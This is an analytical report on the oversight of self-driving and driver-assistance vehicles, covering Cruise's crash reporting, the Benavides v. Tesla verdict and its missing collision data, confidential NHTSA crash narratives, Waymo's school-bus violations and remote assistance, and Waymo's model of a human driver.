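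The day after the crash, engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided the data did not justify it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". He later resigned. Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 percent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

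The financial penalties were small by comparison. Cruise offered the CPUC $75,000 in January 2024, and the commission settled for $112,500. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million under a consent order with NHTSA over its incomplete crash reports. In November, it admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to a $500,000 fine and a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold back a charge and drop it if the company meets set conditions. The admission goes further than Quinn Emanuel's finding ten months earlier, although the law firm had focused on what staff intended in their dealings with regulators generally.

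In December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work, which ended the service for good. GM cited the cost and growing competition, so the crash was not the only reason, but by then Cruise had lost more than a year of driverless service in its home city.

### The federal order since 2025

On 16 June 2025, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) replaced the version that Cruise had breached. It is part of a federal framework that is also meant to speed up the development of automated vehicles in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Sidley, found that the new order kept the basic structure but made some of the duties significantly lighter.

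Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, including those in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or the vehicle hits a vulnerable road user. If the only trigger is that a vehicle needs a tow, companies must still report the crash for an ADS but no longer for driver assistance. Less serious ADS crashes go into a monthly report, and only if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. The order was still in use in 2026. NHTSA described the order's requirements as current in a filing with the White House budget office, apparently from May of that year.

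Five days would give a company time to watch its own video before writing a narrative. This probably would not have helped in Cruise's case, because the ten-day report also left out the dragging. The report was incomplete because the person writing it did not have the facts and the people who had them did not correct it. Under the order, the company also still writes the description of the crash and can ask NHTSA to keep it confidential.

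### California's rules

California also had a crash form with a narrative section, OL 316, but Cruise did not file one. Cruise believed the form applied only to cars running under a testing permit, and its robotaxi was running under a deployment permit, which a company needs for regular driverless service. Cruise did send the DMV an insurance form, but that form did not require a description of the crash. If Cruise read the rules correctly, California required a fuller written account when a test car crashed than when a car in commercial service did. Without an OL 316, the DMV had to rely on the 3 October briefing and whatever it thought to ask for afterwards.

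The DMV has strong powers once it becomes suspicious. Before it would consider restoring Cruise's permit, it demanded a root cause analysis, proof that the changes had been tested, everything Cruise had given NHTSA, and an explanation of why the company had not shared complete data at first. In its settlement offer to the CPUC, Cruise proposed to report more data on collisions and on cases where its cars entered a minimal risk condition.

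Police have had trouble ticketing driverless cars because a traffic ticket is written for a driver. Under a state law passed in 2024, Assembly Bill 1777, officers have been able since July 2026 to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when a driverless car appears to break a traffic rule. The notice goes to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the DMV. The DMV therefore gets a report that originates with an officer rather than the company. But the officer can describe only what the car did, so the DMV still has to ask the manufacturer why the car did it.

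## Benavides v. Tesla: a crash record held by the manufacturer

A court order to hand over crash data achieves little if the manufacturer says it has none. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal crash in Florida, Tesla said for years that it could not find the most important file. The plaintiffs recovered it from the wrecked car's computer with the help of a hacker.

The car was a 2019 Model S running Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, so a human was still the driver. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving around 100 miles home from his office in Boca Raton, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. In Key Largo he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-intersection at about 62 mph and hit a Chevrolet Tahoe parked on the far side. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon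 Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

Autopilot's cruise control was set to 45 mph. Data from the car showed that McGee had pressed the accelerator to go faster, according to CleanTechnica (2025), and much of the legal argument concerned what the system should have done after that. McGee said the car gave him no warning on the screen or by sound.

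### The verdict and the appeal

The plaintiffs, Angulo and Benavides Leon's family, sued McGee separately and settled with him. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame, because the law and the owner's manual require the driver to stay in control even when Autopilot is on. In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom of the federal district court in Miami dismissed the claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation but sent the rest of the case to trial. Stempel (2025) reported in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* that she held McGee's admitted carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible, because he had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. She let the failure-to-warn claim proceed partly because drivers might have trouble finding information about Autopilot's risks in a manual displayed on the car's touchscreen. According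 to Fortune (2025), she also let the plaintiffs seek punitive damages, which punish a defendant and are added to compensation.

In August 2025, after deliberating for less than a day, the jury assigned 33 percent of the fault to Tesla and the rest to McGee. Tesla owes $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million (Electrek, 2026). The plaintiffs say they also turned down "a lot of money" because they wanted the facts to come out in public.

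Tesla asked Bloom to throw out the verdict or order a new trial. It argued, among other things, that references to statements about Autopilot by its chief executive, Elon Musk, had misled the jury. Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026).

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported Tesla, arguing that the verdict could stifle innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). The attorneys general of the three states asked the court to void the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, the Chinese news site iFeng (2026) reported. That cap works out to about $128 million. The plaintiffs replied in September that the jury had heard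 enough evidence that Autopilot was defective and that McGee had been misled about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still pending on 9 November 2026, when Curley reported that Tesla was again blaming the driver's recklessness (2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

### The missing file

After a crash, a Tesla packages data from its Autopilot computer, including what the cameras detected, into a file that the company calls a collision snapshot. Drawing on court records, Trisha Thadani and Faiz Siddiqui of The Washington Post report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that the car in the Benavides case uploaded its snapshot immediately after the crash at 9:14 p.m. Tesla's servers confirmed receipt. The car then "unlinked" its own copy, as Teslas routinely do. Unlinking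 removes a file's entry from the computer's directory, but the contents usually stay on the chip until something else overwrites them.

The copy on Tesla's servers should have been easy to find. In an April 2025 document, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) summarized Tesla's description of its filing system. The system indexes each snapshot by the ID of the Autopilot computer that sent it and later by the ID of the trip, and staff can search by either ID.

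About two months after the crash, the Florida Highway Patrol's lead investigator, Corporal David Riso, took that Autopilot computer to a Tesla service center, along with the unit behind the car's central screen. One of Tesla's lawyers had arranged the visit. A technician plugged the screen unit into another Tesla, copied some data to a thumb drive and told Riso that the data was corrupted. The technician later stated under oath that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it, and acknowledged that the computer had transmitted data during the visit. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, said that switching the computer on put the snapshot at risk because it could start automatic processes such as software updates.

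The plaintiffs tried for years to get the file from Tesla. In 2024 they recovered both units from the Highway Patrol, which still had them, and brought in a hacker known online as greentheonly, who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart and copying their data. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The hacker objected that he would do exactly that if he wanted to destroy evidence. The two sides eventually agreed on terms for him to access the data himself.

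That October, in a Starbucks near Miami airport, he opened a forensic copy of the computer's contents. A forensic copy reproduces everything on a chip, including deleted files, so he could search it without altering the original. Within minutes he found the data marked for deletion and the confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla found its own copy only after this.

It is still unclear how Tesla lost track of that copy. An engineer on the Autopilot team testified that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" it from the central database, but Tesla later told the court that the data had been on its servers all along. David Shoemaker, who manages the Autopilot team, said that someone had probably deleted or moved the data by accident but that he didn't know how or why, according to a Law360 report summarized by Singleton, the plaintiffs' law firm.

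Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, called the company "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. He told the jury that Tesla would never have thought of hiding data that helped its case. The plaintiffs' lawyers believe too much went wrong for it to be an accident. Bloom did not find "sufficient evidence" of intent, but she ordered Tesla to pay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering the data. An innocent explanation is possible, but Tesla would have had to make several separate mistakes that all kept the same file from the people asking for it.

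### What the car had detected

The hacker used the recovered data to make an annotated video of the last moments before the crash, and the plaintiffs played it for the jury. It shows the software detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and, in a later frame, a pedestrian about 116 feet away. It also shows the planned path running straight through the Tahoe, past the signs and reflectors that marked the end of the road.

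Smith said the video proved that McGee would have had plenty of time to react if he had been watching the road. Brett Schreiber, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, said it proved that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending.

By rough calculation, the car covered 170 feet in 1.9 seconds at 62 mph, and 116 feet in 1.3 seconds. It would have needed around 150 feet to stop, so braking as hard as possible at the first detection might just have prevented the crash. Braking only when the software detected the pedestrian would have reduced the impact speed to about 30 mph. But an alert at 170 feet would hardly have helped McGee. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to look up and brake would have had about 35 feet left and would still have hit the Tahoe at around 55 mph.

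If those were the first detections, a useful warning would have had to come before the car detected the Tahoe, for example from a map showing that the road ended. Tesla could also have prevented Autopilot from working on such roads, and the plaintiffs argued that it was negligent not to, because Autopilot was not designed for those roads. Smith's point also holds, because an attentive driver could presumably have seen the stop sign and the reflectors from much farther away.

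The snapshot therefore ruled out the explanation that the software never detected the people the car hit. The jury still had to divide the blame between a driver who stopped looking and a company that let him use Autopilot there. The long fight over the file may have affected that decision. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that it probably had a "significant impact on the verdict", while Tesla's post-trial motion called the dispute an "irrelevant issue".

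### What an event data recorder leaves out

Most new cars already have a crash recorder, the event data recorder (EDR), which stores a few seconds of vehicle data when a hard enough impact triggers it. US rules do not require carmakers to install one, but they specify what an installed EDR must record. For a car of this age, they required 15 items, several of them about seat belts and airbags. The rules cover the last five seconds before impact, with readings twice a second. At 62 mph, a car travels about 450 feet in five seconds, so the record would have covered both detections, but it would not have been enough to answer all the questions in the case.

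| Question | What the required EDR data would show |
|---|---|
| How fast was the car going? | Its speed, every half second |
| Was McGee accelerating or braking? | The accelerator or throttle position, and whether the brake was on |
| How hard was the impact? | The change in speed during the crash, and when the airbags deployed |
| Was Autopilot on? | Nothing |
| Had the software detected the Tahoe or a person, and how far away? | Nothing |
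| Where was the software planning to go? | Nothing |
| Had the car warned McGee to pay attention? | Nothing |

A manufacturer may record more than this, but the rules do not require it. In December 2024, NHTSA adopted a rule that lengthens the record to 20 seconds, with ten readings a second. The longer record would show more of what the driver did with the pedals, but not what the software had detected or planned.

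In a case like this one, an EDR alone would also favor the manufacturer. It would have shown McGee pressing the accelerator and speeding through the intersection, which was Tesla's account of the crash. The plaintiffs' argument depended on what Autopilot had detected, which only the snapshot contained. The DSSAD, the recorder that the UN now requires for automated driving, would not provide that data either, because Autopilot is only driver assistance.

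Police or a hired expert can extract data from an EDR because the carmaker must make a tool for reading it commercially available. No such rule covers the Autopilot computer. After a Model X hit a highway barrier in California in 2018, investigators had data in a proprietary format that only Tesla could read, according to Fortune (2018). Greentheonly read a computer from 2019, but he says that Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he could not do the same after a crash today.

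### Crash narratives marked confidential

The crash reports that companies file under NHTSA's Standing General Order could be a second source of information for the public. But when a company marks a report's narrative as confidential, the public sees only a label in place of the narrative, which NHTSA can still read.

Tesla has used this option far more than its competitors. Of its 3,953 driver-assistance reports, only two lacked the confidentiality label in the narrative field, and one of those was blank. Basenor's *Tesla FSD Crash Data*, a vendor's blog, attributes this count to Electrek and adds that other major carmakers generally leave their narratives readable. Tesla receives crash data automatically from its cars and many competitors do not, so the fact that it files roughly 85 percent of all such reports doesn't mean its cars crash more often.

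Until 2026, Tesla was the only operator that blacked out every narrative in its automated-driving crash reports. In May of that year, Electrek reported that Tesla had made all 17 narratives public. Most of those crashes were not the system's fault, though Electrek found a few concerning. The driver-assistance reports, which cover systems like the one in the Key Largo crash, were still mostly blacked out in September, according to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*.

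The Washington Post sued NHTSA for the hidden information under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records but exempts confidential business information. Tesla argued that its crash data would give competitors free information that they would normally have to spend a lot of money to get, The Drive reported. On 25 March 2026, a federal judge in Washington largely accepted this argument for Tesla's narratives and its hardware and software versions. The judge found that disclosure would cause competitive harm, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026).

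The judge rejected part of NHTSA's case for withholding information. According to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026), the agency had not justified redacting other manufacturers' information or shown that disclosing Tesla's data on the operational design domain would cause harm. Those data are relevant to whether a car was on a road its system was designed for, which was one of the main issues in the Benavides case.

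The trade-secret argument is most convincing for software versions. With thousands of crashes sorted by version, a competitor could work out which changes had helped. The argument is weaker for a few sentences describing a single crash, especially when other companies publish theirs. But the test the judge applied depends on how the company itself usually treats the information, not on what the rest of the industry does. The judge also gave weight to NHTSA's routine approval of Tesla's confidentiality requests, so the past withholding of narratives helped to justify withholding more.

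Tesla also asks for confidentiality when NHTSA follows up on its crash reports. NHTSA opened an audit in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) because Tesla had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened. In a letter the following month, Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its submission confidential "in perpetuity", partly because they contained vehicle identification numbers that could identify the owners. That privacy concern is reasonable, but NHTSA could address it by removing the numbers.

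The argument for disclosure is that people who buy these cars or share the road with them need to know how they crash. CBT News, a trade outlet, framed the Post's lawsuit as a dispute over how much the public may know about the safety of vehicles people trust with their lives. This argument has little force under the exemption for business information, which depends on whether disclosure would harm the company and does not involve weighing that harm against the public's interest.

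Secrecy can also make it harder for a family to learn that there is anything to investigate. In May 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed at 104 mph in Clute, Texas, killing its driver. Electrek's *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in strange fatal crash* reports that Tesla told NHTSA driver assistance was "verified engaged", but that no police statement or news report mentioned it. Relatives who do not know that the system was on have little reason to ask for a snapshot or save the car's computer, and an insurer may soon write off the wreck. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the lawyer Mike Nelson advises Tesla owners to have their insurer keep the car until they know what happened.

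## Waymo and stopped school buses, 2025–2026: remote assistance and a software fix under investigation

NHTSA's crash-reporting order does not require operators to report when a robotaxi illegally passes a stopped school bus without crashing. Waymo's cars did this at least 25 times in Austin and Atlanta between May and mid-November 2025. Waymo blamed a software update and recalled its fleet, but the violations continued. In one of them, a remote assistance worker gave the car a wrong answer.

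All 50 states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. A stop arm is a stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus while students get on or off.

### How outsiders found the violations

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta approached a school bus from a side street as students were getting off. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near the students, and down the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. The opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists one incident reported by the media and none reported by the manufacturer. The agency thought other incidents were highly likely to have occurred, since the fleet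 was covering about two million miles a week.

Atlanta's schools had been recording such incidents since May and had counted six by 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The news led the Austin school district to check video from its own buses, which carry cameras to catch drivers who ignore the stop arm. The district's assistant police chief told FOX 7 Austin, in *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, that bus drivers had not reported any of the Waymo cars.

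By 20 November, Austin ISD had found 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one video, a Waymo car passed a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district sent Waymo a letter that day, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), demanding that it stop driving for about four hours every morning and four every afternoon until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, then asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving during those hours, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall. Waymo disagreed with the district's view of the risk and kept driving.

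### The explanation in the recall

In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to NHTSA and remedy it. Waymo owns all its cars, so its recall consisted of a software update and a report. Waymo filed the report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), on 10 December, after it had updated all 3,067 vehicles.

Waymo attributed the fault to an interaction between an old feature and a new one. It had long programmed its cars to keep out of the way of "priority vehicles" such as public buses and school buses. A software release of 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that it might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off. The software fix made staying stopped for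 a school bus a higher priority than getting out of the way. The report does not make clear whether Waymo also corrected the calculation that the car was in the way.

This is a good causal explanation because it names the change that triggered the behaviour and the rule that turned a wrong prediction into a violation, but it cannot explain everything the cameras recorded. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all dated between 25 September and 14 November, but the two districts had recorded 25 violations by then. Some of those violations may not have led to citations, but Atlanta's cases began in May, three months before the release. Moreover, the recall concerns cars that stopped or were stopping and then set off too early. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports that, according to Austin's head of school transport, some cars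 had not stopped at all.

Waymo's fleet monitoring picked up an early case on 22 September, the same day as the Atlanta incident, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then went on. Engineers later recognized this as the first known example of the fault. In October, they investigated why Waymo cars were passing more buses, and on 30 October a safety committee approved an urgent update. Waymo doesn't give the day in October when the engineers identified the fault, so it is unclear whether they did so before NHTSA opened its investigation.

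On 5 November, Waymo assured the Austin district in a letter that updates were in place. Waymo installed the update in stages between 5 and 17 November, and the last of the 19 violations took place on 14 November, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. Five of the 19 came after the letter, and the district concluded that the updates were not working. That was premature, because the cars involved may still have been running the old software. If they were, the letter was misleading, but the fix had not yet failed.

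### How remote assistance works

The recall report doesn't mention remote assistance, although NHTSA had asked about it a week earlier. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked how the ADS or a remote agent decides that a car may drive on despite a stopped school bus, and requested all video of the agents' involvement. It also requested video showing the relevant signs and signals, including those on the bus, alongside the car's planned path and the paths it had predicted for other road users. It asked for a brief explanation of each decision that led to a possible violation, and for further views of the car's perception and planning if the video was not enough to interpret its behaviour. Waymo's answers may never be made public. In a separate investigation, into a collision with a child in Santa Monica, the published copy of Waymo's reply has blank spaces after NHTSA's questions.

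When a Waymo car sends a request for help, remote agents see its camera feeds and sensor data, and the car's software determines whether to act on their answer, according to the newsletter Changing Lanes. Waymo told Congress in a letter reported by The Verge that the exchange typically takes seconds. The agents work from centers in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars, and that half of these agents are in the Philippines.

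Only Waymo's US-based Event Response Team, which deals with crashes and the police, can move a stopped car, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. The NTSB (2026) found that after the Santa Monica collision, an agent in Michigan called 911 and directed the car to the curb. People at the scene may have to wait for such help. During a shooting in Austin, a police officer scanned a code on the side of an unresponsive Waymo car to reach the company. He needed about 30 seconds to get into the car and nearly a minute more to switch off the system and drive it away, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

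Some other companies give their remote staff more control than Waymo does. Changing Lanes reports that Baidu and WeRide use remote driving in China, while Zoox has a system like Waymo's. Tesla told Senator Edward J. Markey that its agents can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. Markey questioned seven American operators in February 2026, and his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) reports that all seven refused to disclose how often their cars need help. They were more open about how long signals take to travel between car and agent.

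| Company | One-way delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 for US centers, 250 for centers abroad |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 on average, 500 at worst |
| Nuro | 200 |
| Motional | 300 from car to agent, 80 from agent to car |
| Zoox | 333 at worst |
| Tesla, Aurora | No figures |

Markey wants federal standards for the delay and for agents' location and qualifications. His office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. A delay of a quarter of a second hardly matters when a car is stopped and waiting for an answer. How often the cars request help is probably more revealing, because it affects how much time an agent has for each request and how much the fleet depends on the answers.

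### The answer "No" on 12 January 2026

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. A Waymo car with nobody inside, coming the other way on a five-lane road with no median, was the first vehicle to stop. According to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

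Five human drivers also passed the bus. Three did so in the lane beside it after the Waymo car stopped, and a fourth, travelling in the same direction as the Waymo car, passed before the agent answered. The fifth had been behind the Waymo car and followed it past the bus. Nobody was hurt.

The car's perception was at least good enough to make it stop, and its question shows that the software was considering the correct interpretation, a school bus with its signals on. The public record doesn't show how uncertain its classification was, or why. Reuters, in The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), reported that the passing vehicles prompted the question. The NTSB gives only the order of events, which doesn't establish that one caused the other. If Reuters is right, the software treated other drivers' lawbreaking as evidence that the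 bus's signals might be off. A log of the car's confidence that the signals were on, before and after each vehicle passed, could test this.

The car was already doing the safe thing when it asked for help, and waiting for the stop arms to fold back would have taken only a little longer. Asking meant that a mistaken answer could send it past children. The question was also badly worded because it combined two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Asking whether the stop arm was out would have been clearer and easier to check on a video feed.

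The reason the agent answered "No" is unknown. Markey's office asked whether the agent lacked a US driver's license or was looking at outdated images. Neither seems likely, since the Waymo agents without US licenses work abroad and the link to Waymo's US centers usually has a delay of 150 milliseconds. The agent may have had a poor view across the street, seen an image taken between two flashes of the bus's lights, or seen other cars driving past and assumed that the bus was not loading. These are guesses, and choosing between them would require seeing what was on the agent's screen.

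The software also gave the answer too much weight. All seven companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, and Waymo wrote that "the ADS can also reject RA suggestions if it deems it appropriate". But a car needs good evidence against an answer to reject it, and this car requested help because its own evidence seemed insufficient. The safeguard is therefore weakest in the situations where cars request help. Onboard checks that predict collisions would not necessarily help either, because the car could pass the bus illegally even when no collision was imminent.

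If the agent had said "Yes", the car would presumably have stayed where it was, so the answer was a cause of the violation. It was also a foreseeable human mistake, much like the operator's inattention in Uber's Tempe crash. The more serious fault seems to be a design in which one wrong word could release a car that had correctly stopped. A safer rule would require stronger evidence for passing a school bus than for waiting behind it, such as a second agent's answer or a clear view of the folded stop arms. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. When it opened its investigation in January, the trade magazine School Bus Fleet reported that the full findings would take one to two years.

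### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, three weeks before the incident on East Oltorf Street, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some ask an agent to confirm that they may proceed and wait until they get an answer. During the power cut, too many cars asked for confirmation at once.

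In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The cars handled the conditions for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal, agents took longer to answer, and some cars waited at intersections, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

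The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area that day. More than 96 percent of these ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo knows of two cars that emergency responders had to move. Heavy traffic and other drivers caused some of the stops, which did not involve dark signals. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to a Waymo statement relayed by Stanford CIS. Waymo also noted that it can't always tell whether a car needed the agent's help unless an expert reviews the stop. Even the operator's own records may therefore not show whether a human changed what the car did.

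About 70 agents can serve a fleet of thousands if the cars run into trouble at different times and places. In a power cut, hundreds of cars face the same problem at once. Stanford CIS pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets could mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests for help and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. Fewer requests should shorten the queue, but the cars will then make more of these decisions without a human, which is safe only if most of the requests were unnecessary.

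### Did the fix work?

Waymo finished updating its whole fleet on 17 November 2025, so any later violation was evidence that the remedy was incomplete. The school districts kept counting violations, and their totals for the year follow, with the January figures taken from *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026).

| Violations recorded by | Austin | Atlanta |
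|---|---|---|
| 17 November 2025 | 19 | 6 |
| 5 December 2025 | 20 | 6 |
| Late January 2026 | 23 | 9 |

By late January, the districts had added seven violations to their counts, although Atlanta's three could include older ones that it found late. The NTSB later began investigating another Austin case, from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

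On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has solved the problem. It covers 2,895 vehicles, somewhat fewer than the recall did. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that, according to NHTSA, most of the known incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. If NHTSA's total includes the 25 incidents from before then, at least 26 have happened since, many more than the school districts had made public by the end of March.

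Waymo had tested the update before releasing it, but the recall report says only that the validation was successful, not how it was done. A short road trial could easily miss such a fault, since all of Waymo's cars in Austin together had been committing only one or two violations a week.

A better test would compare the share of stopped buses that the cars passed before and after the update. Waymo claimed a result of this kind when it told KSAT, in *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), that the November update had made its cars "better than human drivers" around school buses. Human drivers often pass stopped buses illegally. Austin's buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes, according to School Transportation News. But human drivers vastly outnumber Waymo cars, so the totals can't be compared without knowing how many stopped buses each group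 met. NHTSA asked Waymo in December 2025 how many its cars had met. Waymo has said publicly only that its cars meet thousands of school buses a week nationwide.

The incidents also raise the question of what a company should do while it doesn't know whether its fix works. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, a safety engineer, asks what criteria should make an operator stop operating when there is proof that its software breaks traffic laws. He notes that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars instead of stopping the service. In Waymo's favor, none of its cars had hit anyone while passing a bus, their sensors could still detect pedestrians, and some passengers would otherwise have traveled in cars with human drivers, who also pass stopped buses. But Waymo has accepted limits in other cases. In 2026, it kept its cars off freeways after trouble in construction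 zones and began to lift the restriction only after it had started installing an update, according to a recall report published by NHTSA (2026). The district was asking for a similar restriction because of the school bus incidents.

Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no citations for passing school buses since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a citation depends on a camera recording the violation and someone reviewing the video. If the improvement is real, it may be due to later software rather than the update in the recall. NHTSA would then have to find out which change caused it, and whether any of the changes prevents a car from driving on after a remote agent gives it a wrong answer.

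## Waymo's Santa Monica collision, 2026: comparison with a model human driver

After one of its cars hit a child in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, Waymo defended the driving by saying that an attentive human in the car's place would have hit her harder. Waymo explained the school bus violations by pointing to a change in its software, but this comparison doesn't require anyone to explain how the software reached its decision. It does depend on a realistic model of a human driver and on the moment at which that model replaces the car in the comparison.

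### What happened on 24th Street

The collision happened at about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January, according to preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The Waymo car had just let a passenger out in front of an elementary school. Now empty, it turned left onto 24th Street and drove north past five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the fifth vehicle and quickly crossed the road through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its front right headlight, then stopped almost immediately. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

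Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) puts the speed at impact at under 6 mph. The company's crash report to NHTSA lists 6 mph, according to a copy published as Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026). The NTSB has not given its own figure, but it has video from the car and from a school surveillance camera, so it may be able to check Waymo's figures independently.

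The crash report's narrative calls the girl "a pedestrian" and does not mention her age, the school or the 17 mph. These omissions matter less than those in Cruise's report did, because Waymo told NHTSA on the day of the collision that its car had struck a child near an elementary school.

On 28 January, NHTSA opened its investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given how close it was to a school at drop-off time, with young pedestrians around (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). The agency also planned to examine whether Waymo's cars keep to posted speed limits near schools and what this car did after the impact. In March, the NTSB said all aspects of the crash were still under investigation. A Reuters report of 9 November in The Straits Times mentioned NHTSA's investigation but no outcome.

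### How the model driver works

Waymo said that, according to its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. It calls this kind of model NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict). *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company uses it to test software before release. Waymo puts its software and the model driver through the same simulated emergencies, all started by other road users, and compares how many collisions and serious injuries result.

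The model first needs a response time. In a laboratory, an experimenter can switch on a light and time how long a person takes to press a pedal. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) points out that traffic often provides no such starting signal. A driver who sees a car drifting towards the next lane becomes sure only gradually whether it is changing lanes or just wandering a little. Engström and colleagues (2022), whose method Waymo uses, therefore treat a response as the result of updating a belief. The driver starts with an expectation, sees evidence against it, and acts once that evidence is strong enough.

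To turn this into a number, Waymo uses what it calls the ramp-up time, the interval between the start and the end of the surprising event. It fitted a straight line to data from human drivers who had their eyes on the road:

response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

The model driver responds faster when the ramp-up is short. The drifting car has a long ramp-up because the evidence builds slowly, while a child running out from behind an SUV has a short one. Changing the intercept makes the model driver faster or slower in every situation, roughly like choosing a quicker or slower person from the population. Waymo sets a lower intercept for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles, so its software has to outperform a faster model driver in those conflicts.

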